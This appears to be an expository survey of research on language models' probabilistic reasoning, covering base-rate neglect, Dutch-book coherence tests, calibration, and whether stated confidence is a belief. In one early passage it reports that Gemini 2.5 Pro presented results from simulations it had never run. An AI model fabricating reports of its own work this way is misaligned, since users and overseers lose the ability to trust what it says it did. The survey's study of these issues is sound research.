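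Five open models from 2024 to 2026 had to answer without reasoning first, and all soon departed from the correct probabilities. By the end, they gave the true class on average at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that used Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability.

Three of the models could also reason before answering. When they did, they came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. These models can't have memorized the answers, although they presumably learned the method from textbook problems.

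In a harder version, no simple formula gives the chances of the results, so one has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, identified the need for simulation but had no way to run one, so it reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program.

### When a description competes with the base rate

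ProteinWorld can't show whether a model would look for a base rate that nobody mentioned, because the prompt always includes one. An older study, *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024), removed the numbers step by step. When the question included all the numbers, the best models of that time did well and outperformed people.

In the next test, the prompt described a professor called Jason, picked at random from 100 professors. In one version, 75 of them taught computer science and 25 taught humanities, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The model had to state the probability that Jason taught computer science. The prompt gave the base rate, but the model had to estimate how strongly the description pointed to either field.

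The two answers must be consistent with each other, although no single answer is correct. The prior odds are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other. The same description multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of 9 for any description.

| Description of Jason | GPT-4o, 75 of 100 in computer science | GPT-4o, 25 of 100 | Ratio of odds, GPT-4o | Ratio of odds, all six models |
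|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Typical of computer science | 78% | 74% | 1.25 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Typical of the humanities | 24% | 24% | 1.04 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

GPT-4o used the base rate fully when the description was neutral, but almost ignored it when the description fitted a stereotype. If its answer of 78 percent in the first version was right, its answer in the second should have been 28 percent, but it was 74. In similar experiments with groups of 70 and 30, where the ratio should be 5.4, people's average answers gave a ratio of about 2 for all three kinds of description. People gave the base rate too little weight in every case, while most of the models used it either fully or hardly at all.

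Small changes to the prompt could stop the models from neglecting the base rate. In some cases, replacing "indicate" with "compute", or "probability" with "posterior probability", led them to work through Bayes' rule. They evidently could apply the rule but did not recognize that the question called for it. A model that reasons before every answer may depend less on such cues, but the ProteinWorld results don't establish this because its prompts looked like calculation problems.

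In the last test, the models were given no numbers. They read a description of a graduate student called Adam that resembled a student of agricultural or veterinary science, then estimated the probability that he belonged to each of three fields: agricultural and veterinary science, business, and computer science. When asked separately, the models estimated that business had 4 to 10 times as many students as agricultural and veterinary science. Yet they gave the lowest probabilities for Adam to the fields they judged most common, and their probabilities closely followed how similar he seemed to a student of each field.

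The models' ranking neglects the base rate only if the description is weak evidence. If the description were 20 times as likely for a veterinary student as for a business student, the ranking would be justified. Li and Rui checked by asking the models how likely the description was for students inside and outside each field, and the answers implied that it was nearly worthless as evidence. But those answers also followed similarity closely, so the check is not very independent.

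### Recalling the right figure

Li and Rui then rewrote the Adam prompt four times, each time with more emphasis on Bayes' rule. GPT-4o mentioned the rule but continued to judge by similarity until the last version, when it calculated step by step. The main problem then became its recall of the base rate. When asked separately, it had estimated the share of students in agricultural and veterinary science at 2 to 4 percent, but in its calculation it used figures between 10 and 30 percent.

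Such an error makes the answer wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. With evidence as strong as the positive screening test, a prior of 3 percent leads to a posterior of about 20 percent, while a prior of 20 percent leads to 68 percent, more than three times as high. The best recent models typically make smaller errors when recalling population statistics. If a model recalled the prevalence of breast cancer as 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, it would answer 9.2 percent instead of 7.8. An error of 90 percent, typical of the weakest models, would raise the answer to about 14 percent. Li and Rui recommend putting the base rate in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall it and is less likely to overlook it.

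They also conjecture where the two kinds of behaviour come from. Models may learn to use Bayes' rule from worked exercises in their training data, which would explain why they do best on questions that look like exercises. The neglect may come from training on human preferences, which uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This draws attention to whatever distinguishes the two answers and provides no base rate. The explanation based on exercises is plausible, but the one based on preferences is weaker, because the pairs consist of answers to a prompt, not people from two professions. If the raters preferred answers that took the base rate into account, the same training would teach a model to use it.

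### The Bayesian hypocrisy experiments

A model that knows a base rate may still object when someone else uses it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated five experiments from a 2019 study of people by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji. It collected more than 5,000 responses from GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), both old models by now.

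One experiment concerned a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models first stated the probability that the man was the doctor. The researchers then told them that the man, or in other sessions the woman, had recently performed surgery, and asked for a new probability. The models also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to the models' own numbers. Both models updated in the right direction and ended near 100 percent.

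Three other experiments tested how the models judged someone else. In the first, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and "Person X" said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models always answered that the two were equally likely, as did 93 percent of people. The models and the people then rated Person X's statement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.3 for people, 1.8 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Claude.

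A variation replaced the doctor with a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. People judged Person X less harshly in these cases, and their ratings for the construction worker were not significantly below the midpoint. The models rated Person X negatively in all three cases. In the third experiment, the models could also give Person X up to 30 cents of imaginary money. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who said the man was more likely and 15 cents to one who said the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in either case.

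The final experiment put both tasks into one conversation. Each model estimated which of two people, a man and a woman, was the pilot and which was the flight attendant, then updated its estimate after being told that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it rated Person X's statement about the two surgeons. Each model did this 840 times.

| Final experiment | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
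|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the man is the pilot (median) | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Same, if he spoke to air traffic control (mean) | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Probability that the woman is the pilot, if she did (mean) | 68% | 92% | 95% |
| Rating of Person X, 1 to 7 (mean) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The models' priors were more lopsided than people's, and their ratings were harsher. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness all 840 times.

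A prior of 95 percent may look like an exaggerated stereotype, but comparing it with official statistics requires the figures for both jobs. Suppose that 90 percent of pilots are men and 80 percent of flight attendants are women. (These are round assumptions, not official figures.) The odds that the man is the pilot are then

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 36 to 1

or about 97 percent. On these assumptions, Claude's 95 percent is slightly too low and people's 80 percent much too low. The same holds for the hospital, where the median prior was 67 percent for Claude, 70 percent for people and 73 percent for GPT-4o. If 60 percent of doctors are men and 90 percent of nurses are women, the right answer is 93 percent. The lower answers look like a rough share of men among doctors, with the nurses left out.

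### Inconsistency or a defensible difference

Vitali and Banaji regard the results as hypocrisy because the models use the difference between men and women in their own estimates, then call someone else unfair, inaccurate and unintelligent for doing the same. The rival interpretation is that estimating a rate differs from judging a person by it. Someone can believe that most pilots are men and still think it unfair to doubt a particular woman who has done a pilot's job. A rater may also suspect that Person X speaks from prejudice rather than from statistics, a possibility that Cao and colleagues had raised. Vitali and Banaji reply that the model's two outputs still contradict each other, whatever the cause, because both came from the same conversation.

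But the two outputs concern different situations. The models gave their priors before they were given any information about the individual man or woman. Person X spoke about two people who had both performed surgery, and such evidence can make the base rate irrelevant.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women at a hospital are doctors and the rest are nurses. People in the 2019 study estimated on average that 54 percent of doctors and 16 percent of nurses perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, a man who performed surgery then has an 84 percent chance of being a doctor, while a woman who did has a 46 percent chance, so Person X would be right. But GPT-4o said in 99 percent of sessions, and Claude in all of them, that no nurses perform surgery. If that is so, both surgeons are certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. For surgery, the models' low ratings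 for accuracy are therefore consistent with their own estimates.

The zeros also weaken the claim that the models used base rates well. If no nurse performs surgery, Bayes' rule gives 100 percent for any prior above zero, so an answer near 100 percent doesn't show that the model took the prior into account.

The pilot question is better evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4o nearly always said that no flight attendants speak to air traffic control, which implies a 100 percent chance that a man or woman who did was a pilot. Yet it gave the man 98 percent on average and the woman 92. It treated the same evidence as less conclusive for a woman, much as Person X did. Claude's gap was smaller, and a little under half of it followed from the numbers Claude gave.

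The uniform ratings suggest that the models were reacting to the subject of gender rather than to what Person X said about it. A fairer test would have Person X repeat the model's own estimate, or would use evidence that leaves the base rate relevant. The original study included a suitable example, cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which both doctors and nurses perform.

### Hearsay and reliability

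Evidence often comes from someone who may be wrong, and Bayes' rule covers this too. Suppose that a friend, rather than the laboratory, reports the woman's positive screening test. The friend says "positive" for 90 percent of positive results but also, by mistake, for 10 percent of negative ones. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.096 × 0.9 + 0.904 × 0.1) = 4.2

and her probability of cancer is 4.1 percent instead of 7.8. The less reliable source makes the update smaller, but the probability still rises above 1 percent. It would fall only if the friend said "positive" more often for negative results than for positive ones.

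Most of the models Jhang tested likewise changed their estimates less after what "someone said" than after what "you learned", but they changed them in the wrong direction more often. The table shows this for the three main models, along with the effect of asking for five weighted estimates instead of one.

| Model | Wrong direction, "you learned" | Wrong direction, "someone said" | Average movement, one estimate | Average movement, five estimates |
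|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 17.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.2% | 11.7% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of updates as well as shrinking them. Some of the increase in wrong-direction updates could be noise. If a model's answers vary at random between requests, its updates will go in the wrong direction more often when their average size is smaller. The models also differed in which hearsay they discounted. OLMo-2 raised its probability by 14.4 points after direct information supporting a claim but by only 4.7 after supporting hearsay, while hearsay against a claim lowered the probability as much as direct information did. GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounted hearsay against a claim.

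The format of the question affected the two small models more than hearsay did. When asked for five estimates, they gave far fewer answers near 0 or 100 percent, but they also became much less sensitive to the evidence. A user who switches to this format to avoid extreme answers may therefore get answers that hardly change with new information.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) varied the evidence they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On science questions, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 92.5 percent without any evidence and 98.6 percent with a helpful passage. An irrelevant passage should have left its confidence at the no-evidence level, but the average fell to 86.1 percent. The average was 90.2 percent with a passage that reached the right answer by guesswork or luck, and 87.5 percent with one that contradicted the right answer.

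These figures are hard to compare with Bayes' rule because the model's answer could change along with the evidence. If a false passage leads a model to switch from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts", its confidence levels before and after the passage are about different claims. Jhang's experiments avoid this problem by keeping the claim fixed.

Kim and colleagues also compared passages from reputable sources with anonymous posts, detailed passages with vague ones, and recent findings with older ones. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, but they were not always more accurate. All the passages, including the anonymous posts, contained the right answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models would have relied less on a post that was wrong.

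## Whether a model's stated probabilities agree with one another

Bayes' rule is one of several laws that connect probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys all of these laws, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose a model gives a woman a 12 percent chance of having diabetes and, in a separate conversation, an 80 percent chance of not having it. The two numbers add up to 92 percent instead of 100, so we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing whether she has diabetes.

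De Finetti defined probability in terms of betting and also used bets to test for coherence. The test treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, and assumes that the model will buy or sell at that price. If the model gives diabetes a probability of 12% and its absence 80%, a bettor can buy a ticket on each for a total of 92 cents. One of them will pay a dollar, so the bettor gains 8 cents either way. A set of bets that loses the model money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

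Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using de Finetti's theorem to test language models. By this theorem, no Dutch book exists against the probabilities stated for a finite list of events if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of those probabilities. The test needs only the stated numbers and the logical relations among the events, so it works even when nobody knows the answers yet. If no Dutch book exists, no other test of the same numbers can find a contradiction.

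### A worked Dutch book

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026) applied the theorem to forecasts of stock returns, measuring each daily return in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would lie between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would lie between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but when asked separately about the range from −1 to 1, the model gave 0.8167.

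A bettor can exploit the gap by buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide range. The table gives the bettor's gains and losses in dollars.

| Bet | Paid or received at once | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ⅓ ticket on −1 to 0 | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy ⅓ ticket on 0 to 1 | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
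| Sell ⅓ ticket on −1 to 1 | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments cancel out in every case, so the bettor keeps about 0.011 dollars for a total stake of one dollar. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest guaranteed profit of this kind as their measure of incoherence. With p for the stated probabilities, b for the stakes (negative when the bettor sells) and z for the outcomes (1 if an event happens, 0 if not), it is

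incoherence = maximum over stakes with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1 of [minimum over possible outcomes of Σ b_i × (z_i − p_i)]

This number is also the smallest d for which changing every stated probability by at most d can make the set coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up correctly apart from rounding. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked can't be larger than d. No ticket is mispriced by more than d, so someone who believed the corrected probabilities would expect to gain at most d per dollar staked, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one.

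### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, from small open ones such as Mistral Small 3.2 to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a trading day between August and December 2025. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges and their combinations give 14 events whose outcome is not certain in advance, and the researchers asked the model about each one in a separate request. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model they used for most of their further experiments, produced 345,500 of the study's 365,100 forecasts.

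That model was also the most coherent. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per dollar, and it reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The average for Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.199, nearly a hundred times as high. A forecaster who answered "50 percent" to all 14 questions would get 0.25.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, partly because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve exactly, even a forecaster who knew the curve would have a Brier score of about 0.205, so the models had little room to differ. Squaring the errors also makes small ones count for little, since being off by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the score but being off by 0.002 adds almost nothing.

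Even so, more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the models had training data from after the test period, and a model that had memorized the actual returns would do well on both measures. But its Brier score would also be near zero, and no model's score was close to that.

### Frequencies given and frequencies counted

GPT-OSS-120B's stated probabilities became less incoherent when Andrews and Sarkar added to the prompt the number and percentage of the 60 listed returns that fell in each range. They became much more incoherent when the prompt instead told the model to work out the same base rates itself by counting the returns in each range, start from those proportions and then apply its judgment.

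The worked example suggests that a counting error could cause the inconsistency. Its three probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, rounded to four decimals, so the model seems to have counted the listed returns and used the shares as its forecasts. But 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. Miscounting two returns in a single conversation would be enough to create the Dutch book.

When the prompt states the counts, every conversation starts from the same figures, and the natural answer for a wide range is the sum of the answers for its parts. A model that has to count can make different errors in each of the 14 conversations, and asking it to use judgment allows further differences. Andrews and Sarkar conclude only that coherence is sensitive to the prompt, and one suggestive example doesn't establish the cause. The comparison also covers only coherence, so counting may have made the forecasts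 more accurate even if it made them less consistent with one another.

Other additions to the prompt also raised incoherence. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also raised it. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a user's uninformed guess of 70 percent and from a user's statement of optimism.

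Incoherence also grew when the questions had more logical connections, for example when they concerned two stocks separately and together. The more closely connected sets were less coherent even when the number of questions was the same.

### Earlier tests

Two studies from 2024 had already found incoherence in older models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that ought to equal zero, including these two:

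P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When people's probability estimates are combined in sums that should equal zero, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms come out near zero, those with one extra plus term come out too high, and those with two extra come out too high by about twice as much. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger ones deviated less.

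Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that an underlying set of probabilities is coherent, but that each answer comes from a small number N of mental samples combined with a starting distribution Beta(β, β), which pulls the answer towards 50 percent. For an underlying probability θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 40 and 30 percent for two exclusive events become 41.7 and 33.3 percent, while the 70 percent for their union becomes 66.7. The estimates for the two events then add up to 75 percent, 8.3 points more than the estimate for their union. Another theory, which attributes the deviations to random noise, predicts the same pattern, and the models' answers weren't enough to choose between the two. Neither theory fits the stock example very well, because the estimates for the parts in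 that example add up to less than the estimate for the whole.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned such laws into ten checks on forecasts of news and political events. They tested forecasters based on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and measured how well inconsistency on each check predicted a forecaster's Brier score. The table shows five of the checks and the combined result, for questions from forecasting websites and questions based on news articles.

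| Check | Requirement | Correlation, websites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | the same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least their sum minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
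| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, while on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. There were few forecasters, and better models may simply be better at everything. A general knowledge test predicted the Brier scores with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, not far below those for the combined consistency score.

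Paleka and colleagues also measured inconsistency by guaranteed profit, but they used a logarithmic pricing rule, which penalises inconsistency more near 0 and 100 percent. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, or of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure treats them alike. Under the logarithmic rule, the profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, where one of the numbers is almost certainly far off in relative terms. In the negation check, more than half of o1-mini's pairs were at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6.

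A Dutch book can also exploit the way a forecaster updates. Suppose a model puts a woman's chance of diabetes at 12 percent and the chance that her test will come back positive at 10 percent. Its stated estimate of her chance of diabetes would be 60 percent after a positive result and 10 percent after a negative one. The average of its future estimates is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15 percent, which is 3 percentage points above its current estimate. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives D ÷ (1 + D) as the largest share of starting wealth that such a forecaster can be sure to lose, where D is the total variation distance between its current and expected future predictions. Here D is 0.03, so the share is 2.9 percent.

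### How training on text produces incoherence

Log loss rewards a model for matching the text that follows each context, and this alone can make its answers incoherent. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves this for a simple case in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, and the first group writes 60 percent of the formal texts but only 40 percent of the casual ones. The model with the lowest loss gives the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. A bettor can then sell the model a bet on the claim at 0.6, buy the same bet back at 0.4, and keep the difference whether or not the claim is true.

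Both numbers are sound as predictions of text, since an author's style is evidence of what the author will write next. But a user's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap between them, because log loss does not compare answers to the same question in two contexts.

Dragonevskiy also found such gaps in practice. Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model from 2024, answered the same questions in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Its answers about capital cities were almost perfectly coherent, but its answers about which of two mountains is higher often conflicted. The match between this pattern and the proof was noticed only after the experiment, so it is weak evidence that style caused the conflicts.

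### Calibrated but incoherent, coherent but miscalibrated

A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, and coherent if they are consistent with one another. A model can have either property without the other. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example of each case.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked whether it will rain tomorrow, a model answers 0 or 100 percent and is always right. When asked whether it will stay dry, it always answers 50 percent. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, the first because it is always right and the second because half of all days are dry. But the two answers add up to 50 percent on some days and 150 percent on the others, so every day there is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's stated odds that would lose it money whatever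 the weather.

Another model gives a 90 percent chance of rain and a 10 percent chance of a dry day every day, but it rains on only half of days. Its probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100 percent, yet each is wrong by 40 points. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

Calibration does, however, imply coherence on average. If the answers to every question are calibrated, their averages equal the true frequencies, which always obey the laws of probability. In the rain example, the answers to each question average 50 percent, so the averages add up to 100 percent.

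If a model's average probabilities are incoherent, the model must be miscalibrated, even when nobody knows the right answers. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. The true frequencies can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of the three probabilities must be too high on average. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found totals far above 100 percent for multiple-choice options.) Kato used this reasoning to calculate a minimum calibration error for several models and datasets. The minimum ranged from 0.029 to 0.194 across the seven combinations of model and dataset that passed a pilot test.

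### The claim that the two are unrelated

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, go further and suggest that calibration is unrelated, or "orthogonal", to probabilistic validity. Their benchmark, CoherenceBench, measures coherence, sensitivity to wording, calibration and discrimination. The main tests used one reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and three confidence signals: stated confidence, the token probability of "true", and agreement among 16 answers.

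When confidence was measured by agreement among the model's answers, the model had less confidence on logically easier questions 31 percent of the time, which is the best-known result. The questions came in pairs: a two-step question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and an easier version that supplied the director's name. With stated confidence the figure was only 4.9 percent, but Matta and colleagues point out that this is misleading, because the model stated nearly 100 percent for almost everything. In another test, the stated confidences in all the different answers to a question should have added up to 100 percent, but they missed that total by about 500 percentage points on average.

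A coherent model can also fail the test with the two-step questions. Suppose it assigns a 90 percent probability to the director being Ana and nearly 100 percent to Ana being Spanish, so it answers "Spain" with 90 percent confidence. If the easier version names Boris as the director, and the model has little information about him, its confidence in any country may fall to 40 percent. The model was wrong about the director, but its probabilities don't contradict one another. Some of the 31 percent may be cases like this.

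The claim that calibration and coherence are unrelated rests on the finding that common changes to a model reduced its calibration error but not its incoherence. This can easily happen if, for example, a correction lowers every confidence value but keeps their order. Calibration can improve greatly, but the model will still be more confident on a harder question than an easier one wherever it was before. The finding shows only that improving one property need not improve the other.

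The correlations with accuracy are evidence against the claim that calibration error and incoherence are unrelated, but they don't refute it directly. They compare different models, whereas Matta and colleagues looked mainly at changes to a model, and the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. A general difference in ability could produce the correlations even if neither calibration nor coherence affected the other. Kato's result is stronger evidence of a connection because it holds for any forecaster. Calibration error and incoherence can vary separately to some extent, but calling them unrelated is too strong.

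### Repairs that need no training

The simplest fix is to ask all the questions at once. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into a single request, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would cause. But users rarely list every related event, and this method can't make one user's conversation consistent with another's.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little. The guaranteed profit from the averaged answers can never exceed the average guaranteed profit from the separate answers. Averaging also removes random differences between answers, but GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95 percent of cases, so there was little to remove.

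Another repair divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in it and its rivals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call their version DINCO. If a model knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan, it may give 60 percent confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that merely mentioning a claim makes an uninformed model more inclined to accept it. Their method has the model propose rival answers, asks about each one separately and calculates

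adjusted confidence = stated confidence ÷ max(1, total confidence in the answer and its rivals)

If the model gives each of these two years 60 percent, the total is 120 percent, and dividing by it lowers each year to 50 percent. With five years at 60 percent, the total is 300 percent and each year drops to 20 percent. DINCO gives less weight in the total to rival answers that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. It then averages the adjusted confidence with a measure of how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

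In tests on six models, including Qwen3-8B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method's ECE averaged 0.099 lower than the next best method's on one set of trivia questions and 0.092 lower on a harder set. Here, enforcing a law of probability did improve calibration, although agreement contributed to the result. The division helps because the total tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong, so confidence falls most on those questions. It can't correct a wrong answer when the model is confident in it and rejects the alternatives. If the model gives 95 percent to a wrong answer and almost nothing to the rivals, the total stays below 1 and the confidence stays at 95 percent.

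One can also move an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent one. By a known result that Dragonevskiy extends, this lowers the total squared error whatever happens, but the gain may be tiny. In the stock example, if the return lies between −1 and 0, the correction lowers the total squared error of the three forecasts from 0.5405 to 0.5401. A lower squared error also does not guarantee more correct yes-or-no answers. When Dragonevskiy made a small model's answers coherent in this way, the share of correct answers rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent for pairs of opposite claims, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent for pairs of answers to the same claim in different formats.

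Paleka and colleagues had similar trouble with a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training, which would not require knowing the correct answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly for rewarding consistency across a model's answers, since ordinary training scores each answer separately. They warn that a model could also earn this reward with useless answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

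In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts and against Dutch books reduced its typical incoherence on pairs of opposite claims from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four runs ended with accuracy near chance on questions that required a short chain of reasoning. Some of the failed models gave every claim a probability of 50 percent. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer tracked which claims were true.

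Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers largely solved the problem. Incoherence stayed very low, and accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8 percent over ten runs, compared with 83.2 percent after training on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy registered in advance. The same settings were less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs lost most of its accuracy on facts. These results come from a single-author preprint, and nobody has shown that the method works on large models.

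Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, also trained a model with a penalty for Dutch books. They report that it became more coherent than a model trained with the Brier score, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. This doesn't establish that its probabilities were closer to the truth, because the comparison was only about coherence.

Training a model for accuracy may also improve its consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasts that turned out to be right. The model became more consistent on the checks of Paleka and colleagues, although the reward did not include consistency.

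## Whether a stated confidence is a degree of belief

When a person answers a question and adds, "I am 80 percent sure," they are normally reporting how strongly they believe the answer. The same statement from a model could mean at least three things.

The belief reading is that the model has an internal state that functions as a degree of belief, and that its stated confidence reports this state. The best evidence for this reading comes from experiments on activations. For example, Gemma 3 27B seems to evaluate its answer before it reaches the request for a rating, and replacing the stored evaluation changes the number it states.

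On the imitation reading, the model writes "80" because people often write it in similar places. Pretraining rewards this imitation. This reading explains why models favour multiples of five, and why their confidence, but not their accuracy, changes when they answer as an expert or a layperson. It can also explain why confidence sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones. People hedge more about obscure facts, and models make more mistakes about them, so a model that copied people's hedging would be less confident where it is more often wrong. Questions that are hard for people but easy for models would help to test this.

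On the instrument interpretation, a stated confidence of 80 percent means that about 80 percent of the answers the model gives with that number are right. Anyone can check this by counting. The number can be useful even if the model has no beliefs, just as a thermometer is useful without having beliefs about the weather. But the number can be well calibrated whether it comes from a belief or from skilful imitation, so good calibration doesn't show which one produced it.

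### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they write that a model is 80 percent confident of something. They argue that researchers usually mean it literally, since researchers support such statements with measurements, as if there were a fact to measure.

The obvious alternatives fit less well. "80 percent confident" might be shorthand for a token probability, but researchers also describe models as confident in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. On the instrument reading, the phrase means only that one can get a well-calibrated number from the model. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers say they want honest models, and that some warn that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This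 is good evidence of what the researchers intended, but an engineer who only needs a reliable number can ignore their intentions.

If statements of confidence are literal, they are true only when models have degrees of belief of the same kind as people's. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have them. They set aside what models say about themselves, because a model trained on human text could talk about its confidence without having any. They look instead for the best explanation of a model's abilities. For example, a model that navigates a simulated environment by text commands and then describes the layout may have degrees of belief about that layout, but it may instead be relying on statistical patterns in language.

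A probe trained on a model's activations can also predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true, so the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not work as a belief or come in degrees. In later experiments, changing the activations changed the model's stated confidence or its decision to answer, which makes the case for belief somewhat stronger than it was in 2024.

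Even if models have degrees of belief, the usual methods may not measure them. A stated confidence is sampled from the token probabilities, so the same model might state 80 percent in one conversation and 70 percent in the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single stated number can't directly indicate a belief. Because of this variation, stated confidence can't exactly match a degree of belief in every conversation, but slightly noisy reports can still measure one, and people's reports vary too.

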